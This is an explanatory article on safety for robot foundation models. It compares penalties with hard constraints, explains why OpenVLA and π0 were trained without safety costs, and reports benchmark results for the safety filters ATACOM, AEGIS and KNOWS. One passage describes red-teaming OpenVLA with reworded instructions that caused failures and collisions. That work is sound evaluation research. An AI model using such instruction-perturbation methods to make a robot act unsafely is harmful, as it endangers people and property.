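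Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. Constraints reduced the time spent outside its soft limits by up to a factor of ten compared with an unconstrained policy, but this shows little about how well a penalty for the same limits would have done. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a humanoid robot's limits are penalties during training, so that learning can continue when the imperfect model predicts a violation, and hard constraints when the finished controller runs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends a similar combination, with soft penalties in training and a hard filter during operation.

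### A problem that no fixed weight solves

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. Its main example minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The cosine falls and the sine rises over this interval, so the best x is the largest the limit allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 this is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

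Now replace the limit with a fixed weight c and minimise

cos x + c · sin x.

This curve bends downwards over the whole interval, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the solution breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but has a higher cost than necessary. At c = 1, the two ends are equally low. No weight puts the minimum at π/6, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier of about 0.58, because at that weight π/6 is the highest point of the curve.

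The example is consistent with the theory of exact penalties, because the weighted sum penalises all of sin x, while an exact penalty applies only to the part above the limit. Minimising cos x + w · max(0, sin x − 0.5) gives π/6 once w exceeds √3 (about 1.73), which is three times the multiplier. At weights between 0.58 and 1.73, π/6 is only a local minimum and π/2 has a lower total cost, so on a non-convex problem like this one, a weight just above the multiplier may not be enough. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism.

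An adaptive multiplier found the correct x at every limit tested, but only with a proportional term like the one Stooke and colleagues added to stop oscillations. Without that term, the method either kept oscillating or got stuck at an end of the interval.

### Tuning and accountability

Ramirez and colleagues also object to finding a penalty weight by trial and error. To train a neural network with half of its connections switched off, they needed seven complete training runs before a penalty came within one percentage point of the target. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but the Lagrangian method did with 15 of the same 20 values as its step size. It reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest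 to the target. The 20 weights were far apart, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found one that worked. The Lagrangian multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights they tried.

Their last argument is about accountability. Anyone can check whether a robot keeps its contact force below 50 newtons, and can see if someone raises the limit to 80. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated limit to compare the result with.

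Ramirez and colleagues list five counterarguments. A penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a preference without a clear threshold. Penalties are also easier to use with standard training software, and they often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. Constrained problems can be hard to solve, because training estimates the constraints from noisy samples and may oscillate or diverge. Finally, a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept the first point. They answer the others mainly by saying that convenience does not justify softening a real requirement, and that penalised training is just as noisy and generalises no better.

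The heat pump study reveals a weakness in the accountability argument. Its hard formulation set a limit of zero violation that no controller could meet, and the cap on the multiplier largely determined how the learners behaved. A stated limit is useful only if someone has checked that it is achievable. Ramirez and colleagues do mention a warning sign, a multiplier that never stops growing, and this occurred with the heat pump learners.

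### Optimal prices and optimal policies

The cosine example seems to conflict with a theorem about constrained Markov decision processes. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the highest value of J − λ(J_C − d) over all policies is at least as high as the best reward within the limit d, because the extra term never lowers the value for a policy that meets the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum, even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

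The proof works because policies can be mixed. Each policy can be described by how often it leads the robot to each state and action, with later steps discounted. The total reward and the total safety cost are both linear in these frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are their average. The cosine problem becomes similar if the controller may choose x at random and only the average of sin x has to stay within 0.5. Choosing 0 half the time and π/2 the other half then meets the limit and lowers the average cost from 0.87 to 0.5, although every choice of π/2 breaks the original limit. The weight c = 1 is now the right one, since it makes 0 and π/2 equally good.

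Knowing the right price is not enough to find the right policy. At the parcel robot's price of 4, both routes are worth the same, so always taking either one is optimal. But always taking the fast route causes ten times as many collisions as the budget allows, and always taking the slow route earns less than the robot could within the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result that every solution of the constrained problem is optimal at the right price, but a policy that is optimal at that price does not necessarily solve the constrained problem.

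In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. At the optimal prices, the robot earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the prices don't indicate which one to use. They expect such ties to be common, because a problem with fixed prices always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained problem often needs a random one.

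The proposed remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot operates and to give the policy the current weights as input. When the robot has spent too little time in a region, the weight for that region rises until the policy sends the robot there. Under suitable assumptions, the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one. In simulation, a robot with four regions to monitor met all its requirements in each of 100 runs.

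Paternain and colleagues' theorem also requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin. For neural network policies, the gap is small only if the network can closely approximate any probability distribution over actions. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common networks usually cannot, since they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution. Such a network cannot represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, without ever driving straight at it.

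A budget of zero violates the condition that some policy must stay strictly below the budget, because a safety cost cannot be negative. A suitable weight on the safety cost may still exist. If the parcel robot's budget is zero, any weight above 4 makes the slow route the only optimal choice, just as an exact penalty does above its threshold. In the heat pump experiment, no weight could produce a policy that met a budget of zero, because no policy could avoid every violation.

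## Why robot foundation models were built without either approach

A hard limit, a penalty weight and a cost budget all require someone to define what counts as unsafe. The teams behind the first large robot foundation models did not need that definition because they trained their models to copy people. OpenVLA and π0, both from 2024, were trained this way.

### Copied actions

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers took a model that could already answer questions about images and trained it further on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. At each step, the model receives one camera image and an instruction, and outputs seven numbers that specify how the gripper should move, turn, and open or close.

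Language models produce text in units called tokens, so the team converted movements into tokens too. For each of the seven numbers, they took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values and divided it into 256 equal bins. Each bin replaced one of the least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary. The training loss for one demonstrated action is

L = −Σ log p(bᵢ | image, instruction, b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, 7,

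where bᵢ is the bin that contains the demonstrator's i-th number and p is the probability the model gives to that bin.

Suppose the range for sideways movement runs from −2 to 2 cm per step, which makes each bin about 0.16 mm wide, and the demonstrator's movement falls in bin 140. If the model gives this bin a probability of 0.8, the loss for that number is 0.22, however the remaining 0.2 is spread over the other bins. If it all goes to bin 141, the gripper is at most a fraction of a millimetre off. If it all goes to bin 250, a robot that samples its actions from these probabilities would move 1.7 cm too far in one step out of five, and might knock over a glass.

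Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence, trained on about 10,000 hours of the company's own demonstrations and on public datasets. It receives two or three images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles, and produces a "chunk" of 50 actions at once. Its training method, flow matching, mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε,

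N = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1,

and trains a network v to minimise

‖v(N, o) − (A − ε)‖²,

where o is the observation. (The paper prints A − ε with the opposite sign, but its rule for generating actions needs this one.) The trained model starts from pure noise and follows v in ten small steps to a chunk like those in the demonstrations. Here a large error does cost more than a small one. But the loss measures distance from the demonstration, so an error of 1 cm towards a glass costs as much as an error of 1 cm away from it.

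Neither loss includes a dynamics model, a constraint function or a safety cost. No constraints apply to the chunks, though they may look like the plans in model predictive control. At 50 actions per second, a π0 chunk lasts one second. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the time a robot spends carrying out a chunk a visual "blind spot", because it acts without looking at its surroundings again.

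### Constraints need a state and a formula

The cart's constraint needs a measured distance and speed, but OpenVLA does not even receive the robot's joint angles. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) describe a safety filter for such a model that requires the system's state, a dynamics model in which the action enters linearly, and constraint functions with continuous derivatives. They consider these requirements realistic for most robots on which VLAs are trained, because a typical arm behaves like a set of rigid bodies and its users know its safety limits.

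The lack of a formula is a poor explanation for the robot's own body and a fixed workspace. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists speed limits, torque limits and virtual fences among the common software safeguards in robotics. A low-level controller can enforce all three on the commands of a vision-language-action model (VLA) without changing the model. The explanation is much better for a cup, a cable or a child's hand, whose position the robot can only infer from its cameras.

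Robots can follow free-text instructions and still use explicit costs or constraints. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a foundation model writes the costs or constraints and a conventional planner finds the motion. VoxPoser turns an instruction into a three-dimensional map of costs, and ReKep expresses a task as constraints between points on objects. These are only as good as the model's understanding of the scene. OpenVLA and π0, however, go straight from images to actions, so they produce no intermediate description that a planner could check.

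Theoretical guarantees were also missing. Kojima and colleagues explain that classical robust control gives guarantees mainly for linear systems, while a recent algorithm for robust and constrained reinforcement learning covers only problems with a finite table of states. They wrote in May 2025 that when and how such guarantees could extend to robots run by foundation models "remains largely unanswered". This explains the absence of proofs, but engineers could have added a speed limit or a collision penalty without one.

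### Accidents and computing time

A safety cost needs examples of things going wrong, and demonstrations contain few of them. Learning by trial and error on a physical robot would supply many more. The simpler robots in Safety Gym trained for 10 million steps. OpenVLA makes about six decisions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card, so one arm would need 19 days without a break to match that. If 2.5% of its steps were unsafe, as Safety Gym's budget allows, the arm would spend almost 12 hours in unsafe contact.

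Simulation avoids the damage, and suitable simulators existed early on. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenVLA only months after its release, in a simulator that replicates many scenes similar to those in the model's training data. But the simulator scored whether the robot picked up a can, so someone still had to decide which events counted as unsafe and write code to detect them.

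Computing time was an obstacle, but a smaller one than the size of these models suggests. Training OpenVLA took 64 A100 processors two weeks, or 21,500 processor-hours. Adapting it to a new task with LoRA, a method that trained 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, took 10 to 15 hours on one A100. The model adapted this way succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 70% after full fine-tuning.

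Reinforcement learning takes more compute than this because the model has to generate its own experience. At six decisions per second, 10 million steps would take about 460 hours on one graphics card, plus the time for running the simulator and updating the model. That is a lot of compute for a university group but little compared with the original training run. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) studied reinforcement learning on OpenVLA less than a year after the model came out. The compute required can therefore explain a delay, but it doesn't explain why the early models lacked even a safeguard that needs little compute.

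### Safe demonstrations

Tölle and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on safe demonstrations may pick up an implicit notion of safety. This is their interpretation of how such models work, not a promise by the developers. The idea is reasonable up to a point, since a perfect copy of a careful person would also be careful.

Problems arise in situations that the demonstrator never got into. If a person always brakes the cart a metre from the wall, the recordings contain no example of what to do at 0.55 m, where the cart has to brake almost at once. Black and colleagues describe the same problem for ordinary skills, where high-quality demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn to recover from one. They therefore train π0 first on a broad mixture of data that includes recoveries and corrections, and then on carefully selected examples. This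 helps with mistakes that a robot can fix, such as a badly folded shirt, but the robot can't undo a burn or a broken glass.

Small errors also have many chances to occur. Some of π0's tasks take 20 minutes, or 1,200 chunks of one second each. If the robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting into an unfamiliar situation during each chunk, it would do so in about 11% of runs. In an air hockey experiment, Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned a foundation model called Octo on safe demonstrations, but it still heavily violated its constraints.

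### Benchmarks that counted only success

OpenVLA's developers compared it with three earlier models over 230 trials per model and reported the percentage of successful trials. Black and colleagues also gave partial credit. In their table-clearing task, the score is the fraction of objects that end up in the right container. A robot that puts away nine out of ten objects scores 0.9, whether it leaves the tenth on the table or knocks it onto the floor.

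A safety filter could have raised a task-success score only by preventing accidents that also spoiled the task, and an overcautious filter would have lowered it. OpenVLA's published limitations reflect the same priorities. They include the single camera image, slow operation, a success rate typically below 90% and several untested design choices, but not safety. The focus on task success seems the strongest explanation for the gap, because it applies equally to constraints and cost functions, regardless of the resources a method requires. It may be partly a result of researchers' priorities, though, since researchers who cared more about safety would have built other benchmarks.

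Karnik and colleagues criticised these benchmarks in November 2024. Their method, Embodied Red Teaming, uses a vision-language model to generate varied, difficult instructions for a task the robot can perform, based on an image of its surroundings. In simulation, OpenVLA picked up a Coke can from 19 of 25 starting positions (76%) when given the benchmark's own instruction. With 100 reworded instructions, its average success rate fell to 30.8%. It succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can", and the team found no clear pattern in the failures.

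Failing to pick up a can is not necessarily dangerous, and this result covers one task with one object. More direct evidence of danger came from a smaller policy, 3D-Diffuser, which knocked objects off a table after harmless instructions. One instruction was to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place. Karnik and colleagues present such episodes as examples and do not measure how often they occur, but the examples do show that screening out harmful instructions is not enough. A constraint on the arm's distance from objects would apply however the instruction was worded, provided the robot knew where the objects were.

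### Unsafe successes in 2026

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured safety and success together. They built 66 scenarios by adding hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and forbidden zones near table edges to simulated tabletop tasks. For each hazard, a program calculates a margin q, such as the allowed contact force minus the measured force, or the distance to a hot area minus the minimum allowed distance. A negative q is a violation, and a small positive q is a warning, which adds to a safety cost.

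The margin q is much like h in the cruise control example. Lyu and colleagues could define it for forces, heat, clearances, the spacing between two arms and the order of steps because the simulator provides every position and force. They built every scenario from objects and basic tasks already in the simulator. This weakens the claim that researchers lacked the means to define a safety cost, at least for tabletop work in simulation.

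The table gives the percentage of episodes with each outcome. An episode is unsafe if it contains at least one violation.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 12.5 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 25.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 29.4 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 37.5 |

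Only the first two are foundation models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions instead of tokens (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). An ordinary benchmark would have given OpenVLA-OFT a success rate of 48% and would not have shown that one success in eight involved a violation. Across all episodes, including failures, OpenVLA-OFT broke a limit in 21% and ACT in 49%. These figures leave out near misses and how long each exposure lasted. In one successful episode, a robot lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time in a warning or violation zone.

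The more capable policies were also safer. Lyu and colleagues infer that safety depends on good perception and control, and that filters alone will not provide it. The ranking supports the claim about perception and control, although four policies are a small sample. The experiment included no filter, so it can't settle whether filters alone would be enough. The benchmark also counts doing two steps in the wrong order as a violation, so a violation is not always an accident.

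Ordinary rewording of instructions reduced safety little here, while changes to the scene layout or camera image reduced it much more. This is compatible with the earlier OpenVLA result, since Karnik and colleagues used deliberately difficult instructions and measured success, whereas Lyu and colleagues used people's paraphrases and measured safe success and safety cost. Ambiguous or manipulated instructions also reduced safety sharply in the newer benchmark.

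### More research, but few guarantees

Researchers had hardly explored the safety of VLAs at first, but that had changed by 2026. The tables in the April 2026 survey by Li and colleagues list ten training-time defences (one from 2024, five from 2025 and four from early 2026), 16 attacks (three from 2024, ten from 2025 and three from 2026) and 17 safety benchmarks. These are representative examples, not a full count, but they show how quickly interest grew after OpenVLA and π0 appeared.

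The number of defences is a poor measure of how much protection they offer. SafeVLA is the only one of the ten that the survey describes as training a VLA with explicit budgets for safety costs. Several others mainly improve reliability, for instance by discarding failed trials before further training. Of the 17 benchmarks, 15 run only in simulation. Li and colleagues still regard certified robustness, a proven bound on how much an input can change before it alters the model's output, as an open problem for VLAs. Even such a proof would not show that the original action was safe, which is what a barrier condition or a terminal safe set is meant to establish.

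Commercial practice may have changed less than research. In *From bits to atoms* (September 2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues wrote that industry still concentrates on accuracy and cost, with security mechanisms treated as secondary or "implemented as afterthoughts". They call for checks on planned actions, monitoring while the robot runs, and hardware that can block unsafe commands. This is the judgement of outside researchers, who don't measure how many companies already have such safeguards.

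Factories have the clearest requirements. Li and colleagues point out that the industrial robot standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 require force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops, so a manufacturer cannot let a VLA control a robot without constraints. These safeguards work however the model was trained. They can limit how hard an arm hits something, but they do not identify what is in its path, such as a full cup of coffee.

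## Adding constraints to robot foundation models: ATACOM and AEGIS

Engineers can add a safety filter to a finished robot foundation model without retraining it. Two methods were published for this purpose in 2025. ATACOM enforces constraints that an engineer has written down. AEGIS builds a constraint from camera images and the written instruction, which saves the engineer work but makes the robot's safety depend on computer vision.

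### How ATACOM reshapes an action

ATACOM stands for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) set out its theory in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*. They wanted physical robots to learn by trial and error, so even random exploratory actions had to be safe. ATACOM converts every action with a formula, whereas a barrier filter solves a small optimisation problem to correct an unsafe action.

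Take a constraint k(s) ≤ 0 on the state s. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 and turns the constraint into an equation:

c(s, μ) = k(s) + μ = 0.

The slack here measures how much room is left before the limit, whereas in a soft constraint it measures how far the robot has gone over. The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the directions along this surface at a given point form its tangent space. A robot that moves only in these directions keeps c at zero and, as long as μ stays positive, keeps k(s) below zero.

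ATACOM keeps μ positive by setting its rate of change to μ̇ = α(μ)·u_μ, where u_μ is an artificial extra action and α shrinks to zero as μ does. The barrier condition in the cruise control example similarly limits how fast the margin can shrink.

Suppose a gripper is at height d above a table and the policy commands its vertical speed u. The constraint is −d ≤ 0, so μ = d, and c stays constant if u = α·u_μ. The unit vector that satisfies this is (α, 1)/√(1 + α²), so ATACOM multiplies the policy's vertical command by α/√(1 + α²). With α = 10d and d in metres, a command to descend at 10 cm/s becomes 9.5 cm/s at a height of 30 cm, 7.1 cm/s at 10 cm and 1 cm/s at 1 cm. Sideways commands are unchanged. In this simple version, upward commands shrink by the same factor, while a barrier filter would leave them unchanged.

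The complete formula, as Tölle and colleagues apply it to a foundation model, has three terms:

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s)·a_model.

The last term is the reshaped action. The columns of B(s) are the safe directions at the current state, and the model's output determines how far to move along each.

The drift term compensates for motion that happens without any action. The cart has drift because it keeps rolling towards the wall when the controller commands no acceleration. An arm that follows velocity commands among fixed objects has no drift.

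The error term is zero while the constraints hold. If a disturbance pushes the robot over a limit, the term pulls it back. For example, if the gripper is 2 mm too low and the correction gain is 10 per second, the term commands an upward velocity of 2 cm/s.

Liu and colleagues write the three terms as −J†ψ, −λJ†c and Bu. The matrix J describes how the actions change c, J† is its pseudoinverse, ψ is the rate at which k changes by itself, and λ is the correction gain.

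### Conditions on the ATACOM guarantee

As mentioned earlier, ATACOM assumes that the layer has the robot's state and a dynamics model that is linear in the action, and that it has the constraints as differentiable functions. For an arm under velocity control, the model is little more than the arm's geometry, which the arm's low-level controller already uses.

Liu and colleagues prove that a robot on the constraint manifold stays on it and that a robot close to the manifold converges to it. The proof assumes that the robot is never at more limits at once than it has independent actions, and that its motors are strong enough to carry out the computed action. The robot must also start away from singular points, where the error term vanishes although the robot is violating a constraint. For example, if a robot on a line must stay at least 1 m from the origin but starts exactly there, the error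 term is zero because left and right are equally good ways out. When disturbances are bounded, the theory guarantees that violations stay bounded, but not that they never occur.

The safe directions depend on the robot's state, which changes faster than a large model can produce actions. Tölle and colleagues therefore ran π0 at 15 Hz and the ATACOM layer at 60 Hz. A gripper moving at 30 cm/s travels 2 cm between model outputs, but only 5 mm between layer updates. The layer can run at this rate because it only evaluates the constraints and computes three terms.

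### Octo plays air hockey

In the air hockey experiment, a robot arm had to hit a puck into a goal. The layer enforced 14 constraints, which kept the mallet at table height and within the table's edges, the wrist and elbow above minimum heights, and all seven joints within their limits.

The team fine-tuned Octo on 500 demonstrations from a conventional planner that respected the limits without using ATACOM. They tested each saved version in 500 simulated episodes. Despite the safe demonstrations, Octo alone heavily violated the constraints at every stage of fine-tuning. With the ATACOM layer, it didn't violate them and scored about as often as it did alone.

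In a shorter paper earlier that year, Tölle and colleagues reported that without the layer, Octo's violations increased with further fine-tuning and it scored less often than with the layer. They described those tests as runs on the physical robot, but the longer paper describes them as simulations, so the size of the effect on hardware is unclear.

The team considered Octo too dangerous to run on the physical robot without the layer, since the robot might hit the table hard. With the layer, Octo ran on the robot with what the team calls reasonable performance. A motion-capture system tracked the puck, and a simulator used the measurements to render the images that Octo received. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors in vision, though it shows that the constraints can tolerate errors in the robot model.

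### π0 picks up fruit

The second experiment used a Franka arm, a common seven-joint research robot. The team fine-tuned π0 on about 300 safe demonstrations of putting objects into a box and tested it on three tasks. The table gives the average time of the successful runs.

| Task | What the arm could hit | π0 alone | π0 with ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fruit in the box | The table | 26 s | 24 s |
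| Put a tennis ball in the box | The table and a large carton about 10 cm from the ball | 23 s | 30 s |
| Put a named object in the box | The table and up to three obstacles | 22 s | 22 s |
| Average | | 23 s | 25 s |

All runs with the layer were safe. Without it, π0 often hit the table in the fruit task and knocked over obstacles in the other two, even when it completed the task. Average success was similar with and without the layer. With the layer, success rose in the fruit task, because the arm gripped better when it didn't crash into the table, and fell in the other two, most clearly in the one with several obstacles. Tölle and colleagues present these rates as a bar chart without stating the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The average delay of 2 seconds also excludes runs that failed because of the layer's caution.

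The team used SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images, and combined its outlines from several cameras with depth measurements to place a box around each obstacle. However, they drew the boxes by hand to make sure they were reliable in every run. They covered the vulnerable parts of the arm with spheres, each of which had to stay outside every box. The result is good evidence that ATACOM can keep π0 away from obstacles whose positions are known, but it doesn't show that a robot could find the obstacles by itself.

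The box constraint as printed also has a weakness. Its distance is zero everywhere inside a box and never negative, so the error term cannot push a sphere back out once it has entered.

Tölle and colleagues say the method's key limitation is that it needs known constraints, since nobody can list every hazard in an open-ended environment in advance. A robot could learn the constraints instead, but *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the safe directions then change whenever the learned constraint does. As a result, the same policy output moves the robot differently at different stages of training, which can make training fail unless the algorithm accounts for it.

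### AEGIS finds an obstacle and builds a barrier

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, automated the step that Tölle and colleagues did by hand. Their filter, AEGIS, builds a control barrier function at the start of each task:

1. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
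2. An object detector called Grounding DINO searches the image for that name and draws a rectangle around the best match.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the rectangle into points in space.
4. The software removes stray points, including the 20% farthest from the centre, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the main cluster.

A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's end effector, which is the gripper and its mounting. The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. For every action u_model from the foundation model, AEGIS finds the action u that minimises

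‖u − u_model‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −10h.

This is the quadratic program from the cruise control example with a gain of 10 per second. The gripper may approach the obstacle at up to 50 cm/s when the gap is 5 cm, and at up to 10 cm/s when it is 1 cm. A gripper heading straight for an obstacle at 20 cm/s therefore keeps its full speed until the gap is 2 cm. The program takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

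Hu and colleagues prove that the end effector never collides with the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. Step 4 can violate the second condition. If the farthest 20% of the points include the neck of a bottle, the neck may stick out of the ellipsoid.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

The team created SafeLIBERO to test AEGIS, basing it on a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO. They took 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and added an obstacle that stands near the target object at level I and blocks the arm's path at level II. Each task has 50 episodes at each level, for a total of 1,600.

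The base model was π0.5, a successor to π0. The team ran one set of tests in which the gripper could move but not rotate, and another in which it could do both.

| Motion | Policy | Episodes without collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Movement only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Movement and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Movement and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

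Here the filter raised the number of completed tasks, although filters usually reduce performance somewhat. Hu and colleagues explain that without the filter, π0.5 often knocked over an obstacle, which could then hide or block the target object.

On the longest tasks, however, AEGIS reduced the completion rate with both kinds of motion from 54.3% to 46.3%. After the filter steers the gripper around an obstacle, the gripper may be higher than in almost any demonstration, and π0.5 may then behave erratically and fail to return to its task. By changing the robot's path, the filter creates more of the unfamiliar situations that behaviour cloning handles badly.

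The benchmark defines collisions strictly. Its released code counts one whenever the obstacle's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm, whether or not the robot touched it (Agarwal, 2026, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*). Most of π0.5's collisions moved the obstacle much farther, with a median of 148 mm in Agarwal's tests without a filter.

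Separate rates for safety and success also don't show how often the robot achieved both. Agarwal ran AEGIS again with a different vision-language model and found that the robot completed the task without a collision in 49.8% of episodes, compared with 15.1% for π0.5 alone. About half of the AEGIS episodes still had a collision, a failed task or both.

Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. π0.5 alone hit the obstacles and π0.5 with AEGIS avoided them, but the team shows this in a video and doesn't report success rates.

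### Following a moving obstacle

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to locate the obstacle only once, at the start, because querying the model at every step would be too slow. If somebody then moves the obstacle, the filter keeps the robot away from the obstacle's old position instead of its new one.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the vision-language model. A transformer such as π0.5 contains many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the computation. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads during four episodes and found that a few concentrated on the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, uses the head with the strongest signal to find the target at every step and treats every other object in view as an obstacle.

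Attention in a single frame is noisy, so KNOWS adds up the attention each object has received over recent steps. It then divides the total by the object's size in the image, since a large object would otherwise score higher just by covering more pixels. If no object scores clearly highest, the filter treats all of them as obstacles. A separate network tracks their positions. Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms, and the whole filter takes 49 ms, which just fits into a 50 ms control cycle.

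Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's exact initial position from the simulator but never updated it. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups of tasks. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision.

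| Obstacle | Filter | Collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | None | 82.3% | 15.8% |
| Static | Fixed initial position | 20.8% | 59.4% |
| Static | KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Fixed initial position | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 26.9% | 55.8% |

A fixed estimate of the obstacle's position was almost useless once the obstacle moved, while KNOWS worked about equally well with static and moving obstacles. KNOWS was weakest on the long tasks, where it had collisions in 39.5% of episodes with a static obstacle in the arm's path, compared with 14% for the fixed estimate.

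Attention also introduces a new way to fail. If the selected attention head points to the wrong object, KNOWS removes that object from the list of obstacles, and the arm can then hit it. Park and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. Their barrier function simplifies one that certifies separation, and they call it a practical safety margin.

### Guarding the wrist and forearm

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the end effector, so a robot reaching for a dish can keep its gripper clear of a glass and still knock the glass over with its forearm. Agarwal extended AEGIS to cover more of the arm, with one ellipsoid on the gripper, one on the wrist and three along the forearm. Each ellipsoid adds a constraint to the same quadratic program, which then takes about 2 ms to solve on a laptop processor.

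The extended filter also tracks a moving hazard. Every five steps, it measures how far a set of points on the hazard has shifted in the camera image and moves the hazard's ellipsoid to match. This takes about 3 ms, while rerunning the object detector would take almost half a second.

Agarwal tested the filter in six simulated conditions, with 624 episodes each. The hazard was stationary in one condition and moved at 5 cm/s in the others.

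| Filter | Collisions | Tasks completed | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Extended filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The extended filter's reduction in collisions compared with AEGIS is statistically significant, but the difference in safe success is not. If only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, the collision rates fall to 53.9% without a filter, 23.6% with AEGIS and 13.2% with the extended filter.

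Many of the avoided collisions became failed tasks. On the original SafeLIBERO tasks, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper left 21.9% of episodes collision-free but unfinished, compared with 1.5% for π0.5 alone. When the obstacle is a glass next to a dish, failing the task is better than hitting the glass, since a person can ask the robot to try again.

Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm, the SO-101, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without. The test is small, but unlike the physical trials of ATACOM and AEGIS, it includes counts both with and without the filter.

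### Barriers inside action generation

A filter that corrects one action at a time often intervenes late, as the 2 cm in the AEGIS example suggests. It also changes the robot's path without involving the model. Models like π0.5 offer an alternative because, like π0, they refine each chunk of actions from noise in several steps, and every intermediate version already implies a path for the gripper.

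English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, check this path after every refinement step. They compute the gripper's position after each of the ten actions and its clearance B from the obstacle, less a margin of 1 cm. The path has to satisfy

B_j ≥ 0.1·B_{j−1} for j = 1, …, 10,

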